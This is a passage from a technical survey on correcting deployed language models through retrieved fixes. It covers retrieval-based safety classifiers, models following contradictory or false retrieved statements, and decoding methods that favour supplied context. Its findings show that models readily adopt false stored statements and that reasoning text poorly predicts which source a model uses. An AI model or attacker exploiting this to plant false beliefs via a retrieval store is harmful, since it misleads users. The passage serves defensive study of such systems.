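I2P++, a dataset from outside the training data, was much harder. It combines I2P, a collection of unsafe prompts, with photo captions that the researchers assumed to be safe. I2P has 4,703 prompts, according to *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025), and I2P++ has 29,717. About 16% of I2P++ is therefore unsafe, so a random ranking would score about 0.16. The classifier without exemplars scored 0.165, and Class-RAG with its original library of 7,050 entries scored 0.229.

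The researchers then added 1,691 exemplars from I2P++ and a second outside dataset, Unsafe Diffusion. The score on I2P++ rose to 0.791 without retraining. They repeated the test with smaller subsets of these exemplars.

| Exemplars added | I2P++, original spelling | I2P++, average with altered spellings | Unsafe Diffusion, original spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 | 0.235 | 0.917 |
| 212 | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.966 |
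| 425 | 0.634 | 0.554 | 0.973 |
| 850 | 0.685 | 0.577 | 0.977 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.677 | 0.985 |

The first 212 exemplars produced more than half of the improvement on I2P++ with original spelling, though the score was still rising at 1,691 exemplars. One table in the paper gives the last I2P++ average as 0.912, which doesn't match the table's rows.

The classifier also scored higher with more exemplars in its input. With the full library, the I2P++ average was 0.303 with no exemplars, 0.632 with two, 0.677 with four, 0.715 with six and 0.721 with eight. Most of the gain came from the first pair, one safe and one unsafe. Each further pair lengthened the input and improved the score by less.

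On I2P++ prompts in their original spelling, Class-RAG scored 0.377 with no exemplars and 0.229 with four exemplars from the original library. It also scored higher without exemplars on Unsafe Diffusion, at 0.959 compared with 0.917 with the original library. Exemplars from the wrong kind of data evidently misled the classifier. Part of the rise from 0.229 to 0.791 therefore came from removing those exemplars, and the new ones improved the score by about 0.41 over using none.

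The researchers also drew the added exemplars and the test prompts from the same datasets, building the new entries from 30% of each dataset and testing on the other 70%. This resembles the situation of an operator who has already collected and labelled hundreds of prompts from a new group of users. Stopping a new kind of misuse after seeing it once is much harder. In I2P++, the unsafe prompts are requests that real users wrote for image generators, while the safe ones are captions of everyday photographs, so the exemplars may have partly taught the classifier to tell a caption from a user's prompt. The paper doesn't report what happens when an operator adds one exemplar for one wrongly judged prompt, so it is unknown how far a single fix reaches or how much it spills over to other prompts.

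### Reversing the labels

To check whether the classifier follows the library, Chen and colleagues swapped the "safe" and "unsafe" labels throughout the original library, removed the explanations, and ran the CoPro test prompts again. A classifier that always followed its exemplars would have reversed nearly all of its answers.

It did so in only one direction. Of the truly safe prompts, 99.49% changed from "safe" to "unsafe". Of the truly unsafe prompts, only 12.29% changed from "unsafe" to "safe". (The counts add up to 17,260 prompts, although the paper gives the size of the test set as 16,344, but this can't account for such a large gap.)

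Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which teaches the model to avoid harmful responses. This is plausible, but the classifier's own fine-tuning on tens of thousands of CoPro prompts with the original labels could also explain it. CoPro's unsafe prompts differ from its safe ones by containing a harmful concept such as murder, which a model can memorise. The classifier may have learned to block anything that contains a familiar harmful concept and to use the exemplars only for the rest, which would produce the same lopsided result.

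No test in the paper distinguishes between the two explanations. A test could show the reversed library to Llama 3 before Meta's fine-tuning, or repeat the fine-tuning on a model without safety training. Meta released Llama 3 8B both with and without safety training, and the paper doesn't specify which version it used. If it used the version without safety training, the researchers' explanation is much weaker.

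A later experiment gives some support to the fine-tuning explanation. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, gave models a written policy and content that violated it, then deleted only the violated rules, so that the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply such policies, did so in only 36%. Li and colleagues conclude that the specialised training had weakened the ability to follow the policy. However, they compared different models rather than the same model before and after training.

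Whatever the cause, a library like Class-RAG's will tighten a filter more easily than it loosens one. Adding an unsafe exemplar is likely to help if a new kind of harmful prompt is getting through, but a safe exemplar may do little if the filter is blocking surgeons' legitimate prompts. The test with the reversed library also favoured loosening, because every nearby entry had the new label. A single safe exemplar would usually appear beside two unsafe ones with the old label. To unblock a prompt, an operator should relabel or delete those unsafe neighbours, then check that the verdict has changed. If it hasn't, an exact-match filter can at least allow that particular prompt.

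The near-total change among safe prompts also suggests a risk. A mislabelled entry in the unsafe half could make the classifier block many similar but harmless prompts, and users would then report the kind of error that the library is worst at correcting.

Better training might make loosening easier. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, trained image classifiers on matched pairs, in which the same image appears once with a policy that blocks it and once with a policy that allows it. Part of the training penalises the model by

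max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(permissive policy)]),

where s is the model's score for "unsafe" and m is the gap that the researchers want between the two scores. The penalty disappears only when the blocking policy raises the score by at least m. A model can't achieve this by recognising the image, because the image is the same both times.

Song and colleagues also devised a score that rewards a model only for changing its verdict correctly when the policy for an image changes. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.1, compared with 4.8 for the same-sized general-purpose model from its family and 45.5 for GPT-5.4. A similar method for Class-RAG would train the classifier on some libraries with reversed labels, which would force it to read the exemplars, much as CASPER's random labels did. Chen and colleagues didn't try this. A classifier trained this way would presumably also follow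 a mislabelled safe entry more readily.

### Letting past cases vote

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) developed *CaseLaw* at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote. The system avoids the problem by using past cases instead of a trained classifier at the final step. It compares a new post with cases that moderators have labelled, and the labels of the most similar cases decide the outcome.

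First, a model called NoteCap converts the post into a structured description. This contains the passages that might be risky, a summary of the main claim, the topic and subtopic, and the type of expression, such as a complaint. Lu and colleagues trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts and then froze it, and its output doesn't include a verdict. The system embeds the description and retrieves the 16 nearest cases from a library of 40,000. Case i votes for its current label only if

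cos(post, case i) ≥ τᵢ,

where τᵢ is that case's own threshold. Cases whose risk is implicit have higher thresholds, so they vote only on very similar posts. The label with the most votes wins, and the higher average similarity breaks a tie. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a person.

Suppose nine cases qualify for a post about a breakup, five labelled "low risk" and four "safe", so the result is "low risk". If moderators then decide that such posts are acceptable and relabel two of the five as "safe", the vote becomes six to three for "safe". Relabelling a retrieved case always changes the vote count, whereas it might have no effect on a trained classifier's output. The result therefore depends entirely on whether the system retrieves the right cases and whether moderators have relabelled them.

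Lu and colleagues tested this with 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which experts had sorted into four levels of risk. A revised policy exempted four kinds of post, including those expressing regret over a lost relationship and those factually discussing one individual. The revision lowered the risk level of 10,000 posts, so the experiment tested a looser policy. The table gives precision and recall as percentages, averaged over the four levels.

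| Method | Original policy: precision | Original policy: recall | Revised policy: precision | Revised policy: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 | 76.6 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Retrieved exemplars with old labels | 64.9 | 64.9 | 54.1 | 53.8 |

CaseLaw lost only one or two points, while Class-RAG lost more than twelve. But the paper doesn't say whether the researchers relabelled Class-RAG's library, only that it is editable. The revision changed a fifth of the labels, so a system that kept giving its old answers would fall from 78.6% recall to about 63%, or slightly higher because the new policy would make some old mistakes correct. Class-RAG's 66.1% is close to that. Either its library kept the old labels, which would make the comparison unfair, or the new labels had little effect on the classifier,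 which would be a second sign that Class-RAG is hard to make less strict.

CaseLaw's result assumes that every affected case is relabelled. The researchers already had a revised label for every post, but moderators in a live service have to search for the affected cases by similarity and keyword and review them by hand. With a fifth of 40,000 cases affected, they would have to find about 8,000. Lu and colleagues don't report how much accuracy would fall if moderators missed some.

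Voting also weakens a single correction, because one new case has only one vote and up to 15 others may disagree. An operator could add several copies of it, but too many similar cases can lower performance. When near-duplicates made up three-quarters of a library of the same size, the F1 score fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. Performance also fell when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the least common, with the lowest recall for any label dropping from 76.6% to 51.4%. CaseLaw therefore seems better suited to policy changes that affect many cases than to isolated errors, except where so few cases qualify to vote that one can decide the result.

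It also needs a large library. The F1 score was 64.0% with 1,000 cases, 72.3% with 5,000 and 83.8% with 40,000. The company adds a new batch only after reviewers agree with at least 95% of a sample of its labels. Much of the performance comes from NoteCap. In a test on equal numbers of safe and unsafe posts, precision on safe posts was 66.0% when the system embedded the raw post, 73.0% with an ordinary summary and 85.6% with NoteCap's description. Xiaohongshu's staff built the system and labelled the main benchmark, so an independent test would be useful.

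### Retrieving the policy instead of cases

An operator can also change the written policy instead of using examples. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from the company Contextual AI. It splits a hate-speech policy into passages, retrieves those relevant to a post, and has a language model decide whether the post violates them. The model returns a label, the type of violation and an explanation based on the retrieved text. The model was not trained on hate-speech labels for this task.

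The researchers tested the system on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short statements written to expose errors in hate-speech detectors. The system's F1 score was 0.988, slightly below the 0.996 that OpenAI's moderation service scored when they counted only its hate categories. They then added three groups to the policy's list of protected identities: Trump voters, furries (people who identify with animal characters) and homeless people. On 1,380 new statements about these groups, the system scored 0.972. OpenAI's service, unchanged and in its default setting, scored 0.968, so this result alone is weak evidence that the new policy text accounts for the system's score.

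Removing the groups one at a time was a better test. Once a group was removed from the list, the correct label for an attack on it became "non-hateful". The system correctly labelled 97% to 99% of all statements about the removed group. Even if all its errors were on attacks, it allowed at least 96% of the attacks, most of which it had flagged when the group was on the list.

The exemptions sometimes affected other groups. The table shows the percentage of attacks on the groups still protected that the system flagged.

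| Policy | Trump voters | Furries | Homeless people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three protected | 94.1 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
| Trump voters exempt | – | 97.7 | 99.2 |
| Furries exempt | 86.4 | – | 98.6 |
| Homeless people exempt | 85.0 | 98.0 | – |

Exempting furries or homeless people caused the system to miss more attacks on Trump voters, who were still on the list. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping definitions or terms in the policy were the cause. With furries exempt, the system also wrongly flagged more harmless statements about Trump voters, so it hadn't simply become more lenient. An operator who edits one line of a policy should retest the groups that the edit doesn't mention.

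This system's language model derives from Llama 3.3, a later relative of the model in Class-RAG, yet it loosened almost completely when the policy changed. That counts against the idea that Llama's safety training alone prevents loosening. But the two systems aren't closely comparable, because Contextual AI had further trained its model to rely on supplied documents, and a policy may be easier to follow than four exemplars without explanations.

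Policy text is convenient when an operator can state the change in a sentence. Removing a name from a list is a very simple policy change, and the test statements came from templates that named the group explicitly. CaseLaw's exemption for factual discussion of an individual requires more judgement, since the system must decide whether a post about one man is about men in general. An operator may need to store labelled cases with the rule to clarify that boundary.

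## When the fix contradicts what the model has learned

Most hotfixes replace an answer that the model has learned, so the model's input conflicts with its training. Even with the Acme fix in its input, the model may still give the old, wrong answer, "Hale". It may also make the opposite mistake and follow a fix that it should disregard, because an operator stored a false statement or because the system retrieved a true one for a similar question to which it doesn't apply, such as "Who ran Acme in 2015?".

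Reducing one failure tends to increase the other. For example, CASPER's guiding tag improved results with suitable exemplars but lowered accuracy on ordinary queries. A model can also resist correction more in one direction than the other. Class-RAG's classifier switched from "safe" to "unsafe" far more easily than from "unsafe" to "safe".

### Exemplars with reversed labels

In an early study of this conflict, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the exemplars' labels in tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or negative. Each prompt held 16 exemplars per label, and the researchers scored the answers against the true labels. A model's accuracy would fall below 50%, the level of guessing, if it followed the exemplars and stay at its usual level if it ignored them.

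OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy over six tasks when its exemplars were correct. When every exemplar's label was reversed, its accuracy fell to 22.5%, so it followed the reversed labels about three-quarters of the time. Smaller models hardly changed their answers, and the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell only to chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can use exemplars to override what they learned in training.

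The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31% with reversed labels, but the versions that Google had further trained on instructions never fell clearly below chance. That training seems to have strengthened the models' reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings. text-davinci-002 is an exception, since it also belonged to a family of instruction-trained models.

Larger models do not always follow their input more readily. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) used NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages in which a random name replaces the right answer. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the passage's answer 11.7% of the time, and the 30-billion-parameter version only 9.6%. This result may be compatible with the label tests, because those used 32 exemplars that all pointed the same way, while NQ-Swap supplies one passage, which is usually closer to what a hotfix provides.

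Krishna Kumar (2025) repeated the label test on eight small open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight exemplars. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged the sentiment of film reviews with 90.4% accuracy without exemplars and 47.4% after eight exemplars with reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* claims in its full title that small models cannot flip their labels, and reports an "override rate" of zero. The rate is zero by definition, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its reverse. After the eight reversed exemplars, 52.6% of Llama's answers matched the reversed label.

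One reversed exemplar lowered the same model's accuracy on sentiment by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also found that getting a model to follow reversed sentiment labels took many more exemplars than getting it to adopt a persona. Model size may matter less than Wei and colleagues thought, since *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models learned reversed labels from exemplars, including two with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters.

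Reversed labels are an extreme conflict because they contradict the meaning of the label words. A hotfix more often contradicts a single fact, and researchers have tested this kind of conflict on more capable models.

### Three regimes of conflict

Studies of contradicted facts have given very different results. In one from 2021, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time when a passage contradicted it. In one from 2024, they adopted the passage's answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that studies in this field have mixed up three situations:

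- **Regime 1:** The model sees one document and a question, and nothing in the input brings up its own answer. The quality of the document matters most, especially whether it is coherent and assertive.
- **Regime 2:** The model's own answer and the document are both in play, for instance because the model has already answered. How firmly the model learned the fact matters most.
- **Regime 3:** The instructions determine which source the model should use.

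By this account, the 2021 and 2024 studies both fall under Regime 1 but used documents of different quality. The 2021 study swapped a name in a passage whose other details still fitted the original name, while the 2024 study used fluent text written to support the new answer.

To test the framework, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset of simple factual questions, and divided them into three groups by their subjects' Wikipedia page views. Each question came with a false statement. For example, when the question asked who directed the film *Supercock*, the statement named David Nutter instead of the actual director, Gus Trikonis.

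The Regime 1 prompt contained only the false statement and the question. In Regime 2, the conversation included the model's earlier answer, and the user then said that a new source disagreed and gave the false statement. The Regime 3 test used 100 of the questions, with instructions either to answer only from the document or to use the model's own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the false statement.

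| Model | Regime 1: obscure facts | Regime 1: famous facts | Regime 2: obscure facts | Regime 2: famous facts | Regime 3: told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 41 |

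In Regime 1, four of the five models followed almost every false statement, even about famous subjects. The prompt gave them no way to tell a false statement from a genuine update. The results are therefore encouraging for an operator with a correct fix, but they also raise the worry that a model would follow a mistake in the store.

Telling the models to use only the document made them even more compliant, and every answer that matched either candidate matched the false one. Telling them to disregard the document worked well on Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini but much less well on DeepSeek and Llama. The last column counts all 100 questions, using the paper's breakdown by fame. The paper's own averages, which run from 6% to 71%, leave out answers that matched neither candidate. These made up about 34 of Claude's 100 answers and 49 of Gemini's, so models told to disregard the document often gave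 a third answer or a hedge instead of the answer they had learned.

In Regime 2, fame mattered in most of the models. Jeripity Venkata fitted this relationship for each one:

log(odds of following) = a + β · log(page views + 1)

The estimates of β ranged from −0.38 to −0.50. For Claude, β was −0.39, so a tenfold increase in page views multiplies the odds by e^(−0.39 × 2.30), or about 0.41. If Claude followed 90% of false statements about one subject (odds of 9 to 1), it would follow about 79% of those about a subject with ten times the page views (odds of 3.7 to 1). Gemini's gradient was weak and disappeared under some ways of counting. DeepSeek's rates were low partly because a quarter of its answers matched neither candidate.

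The paper is a single-author preprint, and its questions cover a narrow range, mostly the directors, genres and authors of creative works. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the false statements had no correct knowledge to override. The figures for famous facts are therefore the better test. The paper's safety discussion gives 94.6% as the rate at which GPT-5.5 followed false statements about well-known facts in Regime 2, but that is the rate for obscure facts, and the rate for well-known ones is 71.0%.

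### What moves a fix from one regime to another

A fix retrieved for a fresh question belongs in Regime 1, where it will usually prevail. It can move to Regime 2 if the user has already received the wrong answer. Suppose someone asks who runs Acme, the model says "Hale", the user objects, and only then does the system retrieve the fix, so the old answer is already in the conversation. Across all 450 questions, GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.4% of the time when the question was fresh, but 84.0% when the conversation included its old answer. Telling GPT-5.5 in a single message that it had previously given another answer had almost no effect, and it still followed the document 98.2% of the time.

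This suggests asking the question again in a new conversation that contains the fix but not the old answer, though Jeripity Venkata didn't test this remedy. It might also help with a separate weakness. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models made limited use of feedback over several turns, though larger models did better. A model may ignore a correction because it fails to work out how to use it, even if the correction contradicts nothing the model has learned.

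An old document can have the same effect as an old answer. If the system retrieves both the Acme fix and a press release that names Hale, the model can choose between them. Jeripity Venkata counts this as Regime 2, because earlier studies found that models prefer whichever passage agrees with their training. MeLLo, a multi-step method in which the model answers each step before checking the store, may also create a similar choice by making the model write "Hale" first.

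An instruction can move a fix into Regime 3. "Answer only from the corrections below" would make the model name Ruiz, but would also forbid it to use what it has learned about Ruiz, such as which university Ruiz attended. A narrower instruction might give corrections relevant to the question precedence over anything the model has learned. This should let the model use the rest of what it has learned, though the experiment tested only the two extreme instructions.

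The kind of fact may matter too. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability predicts a model's resistance to a contradicting passage better than its popularity does. Jeripity Venkata measured changeability by how often people had edited the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, and found no effect after accounting for popularity. Both findings could be right, because people can edit an entry often without the fact itself changing, as when they edit a film's entry but its director stays the same. The first finding is a problem for hotfixes because facts that change, such as a chief executive's name, are the ones that most often need correcting.

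Even an irrelevant fix can do harm. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study of six models in which adding unrelated text to a question displaced the trained answer in more than 60% of cases. A near miss can therefore do harm even without containing a plausible wrong answer, although the models in that study were older.

### When the model reasons about the fix

Models that reason in writing before they answer have more opportunity to detect a contradiction. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in multimodal models, which take images and text. In one example, the image shows the central library of UNAM, the national university in Mexico City, but the edited fact identifies the institution as Brasenose College, Oxford. The model described the library, acknowledged the edited fact, rejected it because of the image, and gave its original answer.

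The researchers separated edits that fitted the image from those that contradicted it. They placed each edited fact directly in the input, so retrieval could not fail. An answer counted as a success only if it gave the edited fact and the model's reasoning relied on it. The table shows the success rate for a new photograph of the same subject.

| Model | Edit compatible with the image (%) | Edit contradicts the image (%) |
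|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (no written reasoning) | 99.7 | 92.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (general-purpose) | 23.7 | 6.1 |
| Vision-R1 (reasoning model) | 57.2 | 10.8 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the rejections to the models' ability to reason against an edit. The fall from 57.2% to 10.8% in Vision-R1 fits that explanation, but Qwen2.5-VL, which they describe as having no built-in reasoning, did even worse. LLaVA-1.5 may have followed the edits because it is weaker and less able to recognise what is in the photograph. The scoring may also exaggerate the failures, since it counts a right answer as a failure if the written reasoning doesn't mention the edit.

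This conflict also differs from the Acme case because the input itself contains evidence against the fix, in the form of the image, in addition to whatever the model learned in training. The closest equivalent in text would be an old document that names Hale. Where the edit contradicts the image, the edit is false, so a user who wanted the truth would want the model to reject it.

Text-only studies haven't found the same general refusal. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 prioritizes its input over what it has learned when the two conflict. When Ren and colleagues gave retrieved facts to a smaller reasoning model, it also produced the new answer for at least 85% of stored questions.

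*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) is the nearest text-only counterpart to CRANE. It put 200 PopQA questions to eight models or model versions, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their built-in reasoning on and off. Gemini followed the contradicting document in 298 of about 600 answers with reasoning and 286 without. Claude did so in 262 with reasoning and 284 without. These totals combine several instructions, including one to disregard the document, so opposite changes under different instructions could cancel out. When told to answer only from the document, no model gave its own answer instead.

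The written reasoning was a poor guide to which source the model would choose. Jeripity Venkata found 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two instructions, and used embeddings to compare the reasoning behind each answer. The average cosine similarity was 0.784, against 0.817 for pairs that reached the same answer and 0.140 for unrelated questions. In one example, a document called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. Claude recited the same facts about his comets and guitar teaching both times, but once allowed that there might be another Seki who was a politician and once rejected the claim. An operator who wants to know whether a fix has worked should therefore check the answer itself.

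Even when a model doesn't reject a fix outright, it may reason less well with it. *MemoReason* (2026) compares factual documents with fictitious versions that have the same structure and require the same reasoning, and reports lower performance on the fictitious ones. Reasoning over a document that doesn't match the model's knowledge seems to be harder, even when the document contains all the information needed. The text-only evidence is still limited. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) called the effect of edits on reasoning models largely unexplored, and later studies cover few models.

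Huang and colleagues addressed such conflicts by training a model to use the edited fact. Their system, also called CRANE, retrieves edited facts for a version of Qwen2.5-VL that they fine-tuned on 6,000 worked examples and then trained with rewards. For conflicts, one reward required the model to acknowledge what the image showed, then write a word such as "however" and answer with the edited fact. The success rate on contradictory edits rose to 96.9%, higher than the 90.5% for compatible ones.

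Edits about other subjects also affected the trained model. It kept irrelevant edits out of both its reasoning and its answer for only 68.1% of unrelated questions with images, compared with 84.5% for the original model with edits in its input. On text questions, the figure was 97.6%. The researchers attribute the image failures to retrieval, but they report that the system retrieved an irrelevant edit for only 18.5% of those questions, too few to explain all of the 31.9% that failed. Adding a retrieval threshold raised the success rate on image questions from 68.1% to 75.4%.

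### Adjusting the model's output

Some remedies need no training because they change the probabilities from which the model picks each word. Context-aware decoding, the method that Shi and colleagues introduced, runs the model twice for every word, once with the fix in the input and once without it. It then favours the words that the fix made more likely:

adjusted p(y) ∝ p(y | fix, query) × [p(y | fix, query) / p(y | query)]^α

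The ratio in brackets is above 1 if the fix raised the probability of word y and below 1 if the fix lowered it. The setting α controls the strength of the adjustment, and at α = 0 the model behaves as usual. After the multiplication, the system rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In terms of logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities, the same formula is

adjusted score = (1 + α) · logit with the fix − α · logit without the fix.

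Suppose the model gives "Hale" a probability of 0.90 without the Acme fix and 0.55 with it, while "Ruiz" rises from 0.02 to 0.40. The fix has had a large effect, but "Hale" is still ahead. With α = 1, the calculation is:

Hale: 0.55 × (0.55 / 0.90) = 0.34
Ruiz: 0.40 × (0.40 / 0.02) = 8.00

After rescaling, with a little probability left for other words, "Ruiz" has a probability of 96%.

Shi and colleagues set α to 1 for conflicts and 0.5 for summaries. On NQ-Swap, the method raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%. An instruction-trained Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, since it already followed most of the altered passages. On the same kind of question with unaltered passages, LLaMA-30B also improved, but Flan-T5 fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

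Context-aware decoding may be less effective in the cases an operator cares about most, where the model keeps its old answer despite the correction. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) selected questions on which three newer models had kept their old answers despite an altered passage. Context-aware decoding made the models adopt the passage's answer in only 8% to 17% of these cases.

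A newer method applies a lighter version of the same adjustment. LightEdit, from Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, first uses a trained selector to discard retrieved facts that don't bear on the query. It then suppresses the old answer when the model chooses the first token (a word or part of a word) of its reply:

adjusted score(x) = log p(x | fix, query) − α · log p(x | subject and relation, no fix)

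The paper writes the last term only for the old answer's first token. Subtracting that same number from every candidate's score would change nothing, so the version here uses each candidate's own value. A candidate that was likely before the fix then gains less than one that was unlikely. The recommended α is 0.2.

Both formulas depend only on how the fix changes the probabilities, not on whether the fix is true. The next table compares the Acme question with the near miss about 2015, where "Hale" is the right answer. The first two columns of probabilities are invented, and the last two are calculated from the formulas. All figures are percentages, and other words make up the rest.

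| Query | Candidate | Without the fix | With the fix | Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | Suppression, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs Acme? | Ruiz (right) | 2 | 40 | 96 | 58 |
| Who runs Acme? | Hale | 90 | 55 | 4 | 37 |
| Who ran Acme in 2015? | Ruiz | 2 | 25 | 84 | 41 |
| Who ran Acme in 2015? | Hale (right) | 85 | 70 | 15 | 54 |

On the near miss, the model would have answered correctly with the fix in its context, but context-aware decoding makes it confidently wrong. The lighter suppression leaves the correct answer, "Hale", as the most likely one but raises the chance of the wrong answer from 25% to 41%. A false fix about Acme's current chief executive would gain exactly as much as the true one does in the first two rows. Shi and colleagues point out that a text with no influence on the model's predictions is harmless at any setting, because the ratio is then 1. Near misses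 do influence predictions, and Shi and colleagues didn't test any. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) addresses how to keep such adjustments from making answers worse.

Jung and colleagues stored 1,000 edits for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On ZsRE, suppression at α = 0.2 raised accuracy from 89.8% to 95.4% on stored questions and to 94.8% on paraphrases. At α = 0.5, both scores were lower than without suppression. Accuracy on stored questions fell to 84.8% when they applied suppression to every token instead of only the first.

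The selector had a much larger effect on spillover. With it, LightEdit left 99.7% of unrelated answers unchanged. Removing it cut that to about 46%, whether or not suppression was on, so suppression added no measurable spillover in this experiment beyond what the irrelevant facts caused. However, the experiment used the mild setting, and its results don't isolate near misses like those in the table.

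Zhang and colleagues instead strengthen a few of the model's internal features that make it follow the passage. They report an average accuracy gain of 18% over the best earlier method that changes many features at once. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) urges caution about a related technique, citing evidence that the model components that favour the input and those that favour memory can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

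### How far a model should defer

Operators often have information that the model can't have. If Ruiz took over after the model's training ended, nothing in the weights could show that the fix is right, and any correct fix about a recent change will appear wrong when checked against them. A model that weighs fixes against what it learned in training will therefore reject some correct ones. It will also do so unevenly, accepting a fix about an obscure company but rejecting the same fix about a famous one. A store of fixes is easier to operate when its effects are predictable.

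On the other side, the store and the retriever make mistakes that the model is sometimes able to catch. Suppose a retrieved fix is right for the query with probability p. Let B be the benefit of correcting a wrong answer and L the loss from spoiling a right one. If the model would be wrong whenever the fix is right, and right whenever it isn't, following the fix is worthwhile when

p · B > (1 − p) · L, or p > L / (B + L).

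The fix needs to be right more than half the time if a spoiled answer is as bad as a missed correction, and more than 90% of the time if it is nine times as bad. In the earlier example, the gate used fixes correctly 95 times and wrongly 999 times, so p was less than 9%. A model that deferred completely behind that gate would do far more harm than good. After a strict relevance check like the one in EREN or LightEdit, p could be high enough to justify nearly complete deference.

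A model's resistance is useful only if it is stronger against wrong fixes than against right ones, and there is some evidence that it can be. *IRB* (2026), an automatically generated benchmark, found that reasoning models were more reliable than others when they knew the answer and the retrieved text was wrong. The three-regime study included a test that reminded the model of its earlier answer within a single message. In that test, Llama followed 83.0% of the false statements when its own answer had been wrong and 56.6% when it had been right. Claude's rates were 95.4% and 93.2%, and GPT-5.5's were 98.3% and 98.2%, so those two models' knowledge gave them almost no protection.

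Whether resistance helps also depends on the kind of fact. The director of *The Dark Knight* will always be Christopher Nolan, so a stored statement that names someone else is almost certainly a mistake, and the model's memory is a good check on it. That memory can't verify who runs Acme today, because the chief executive may have changed since training. How often a fact appeared in training doesn't distinguish these cases, since a famous company's former chief executive may have appeared as often as a famous director.

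If people have reviewed the stored fixes, it is therefore better to let the model defer to them and to focus on checking each fix before storing it and each match before using it. The wording of a fix can also help the model apply it correctly. Unlike the bare statement "Acme's chief executive is Ruiz", the fix "Ruiz replaced Hale as Acme's chief executive in March 2026" explains why the model learned Hale's name and gives it grounds to answer "Hale" when someone asks about 2015.

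It makes sense for the model to resist entries more when nobody has reviewed them, such as complaints that the system stores automatically. Jeripity Venkata suggests instructing models to verify claims from unverified sources against their own knowledge, but didn't test this wording. Applying it to the whole store would weaken good fixes along with bad ones. An operator could instead use one wording for approved fixes and another for everything else. To set the two wordings, a tester could store true fixes, deliberately false ones and a few near misses, then count how often the model follows each kind.

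## Keeping many fixes correct, current and secure

An operator with one fix can reread it every month and write its near misses by hand. With thousands of fixes, nobody remembers them all. Some will give different answers to the same question. Others will go out of date, or correct an error that a newer model no longer makes.

Wrong matches also add up as the store grows. If each fix wrongly matches a random query with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n fixes does so is

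1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q at one in 100,000, this is about 0.1% for 100 fixes and 9.5% for 10,000. In practice, many fixes concern the same few products, so wrong matches would be concentrated in questions about those products. There is little evidence from large stores. The 100 fixes that Hazoom and colleagues tested on random queries came from seven customers, an average of about 14 each.

Contradictions between fixes are easier to find when someone adds a fix, because the system can retrieve the stored fixes closest to the new one and show them to the person who approves it. Finding them later is hard, since 10,000 fixes form about 50 million pairs.

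### Two fixes for the same post

Suppose Acme changes its chief executive again, and Lind replaces Ruiz. The store now holds two fixes:

| | March fix | September fix |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Acme's chief executive is Ruiz | Acme's chief executive is Lind |
| True from | 1 March 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| True until | 1 September 2026 | no end date |
| Date stored | 3 March 2026 | 4 September 2026 |
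| Scope | the parent company | the parent company |

In October, a user asks "Who runs Acme?" and the system retrieves both fixes. Similarity can't show which is current, because the two statements differ only in a name. If the model sees them without dates, it may pick the one that agrees with its training, a tendency that Jeripity Venkata notes in earlier studies. For a model that learned about Ruiz in training, that would be the outdated fix. A margin rule like the one in Singh's INLAY could do worse, since it would reject both fixes and an older model would go back to "Hale".

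The dates and the scope settle it. A fix applies to a question about time t if

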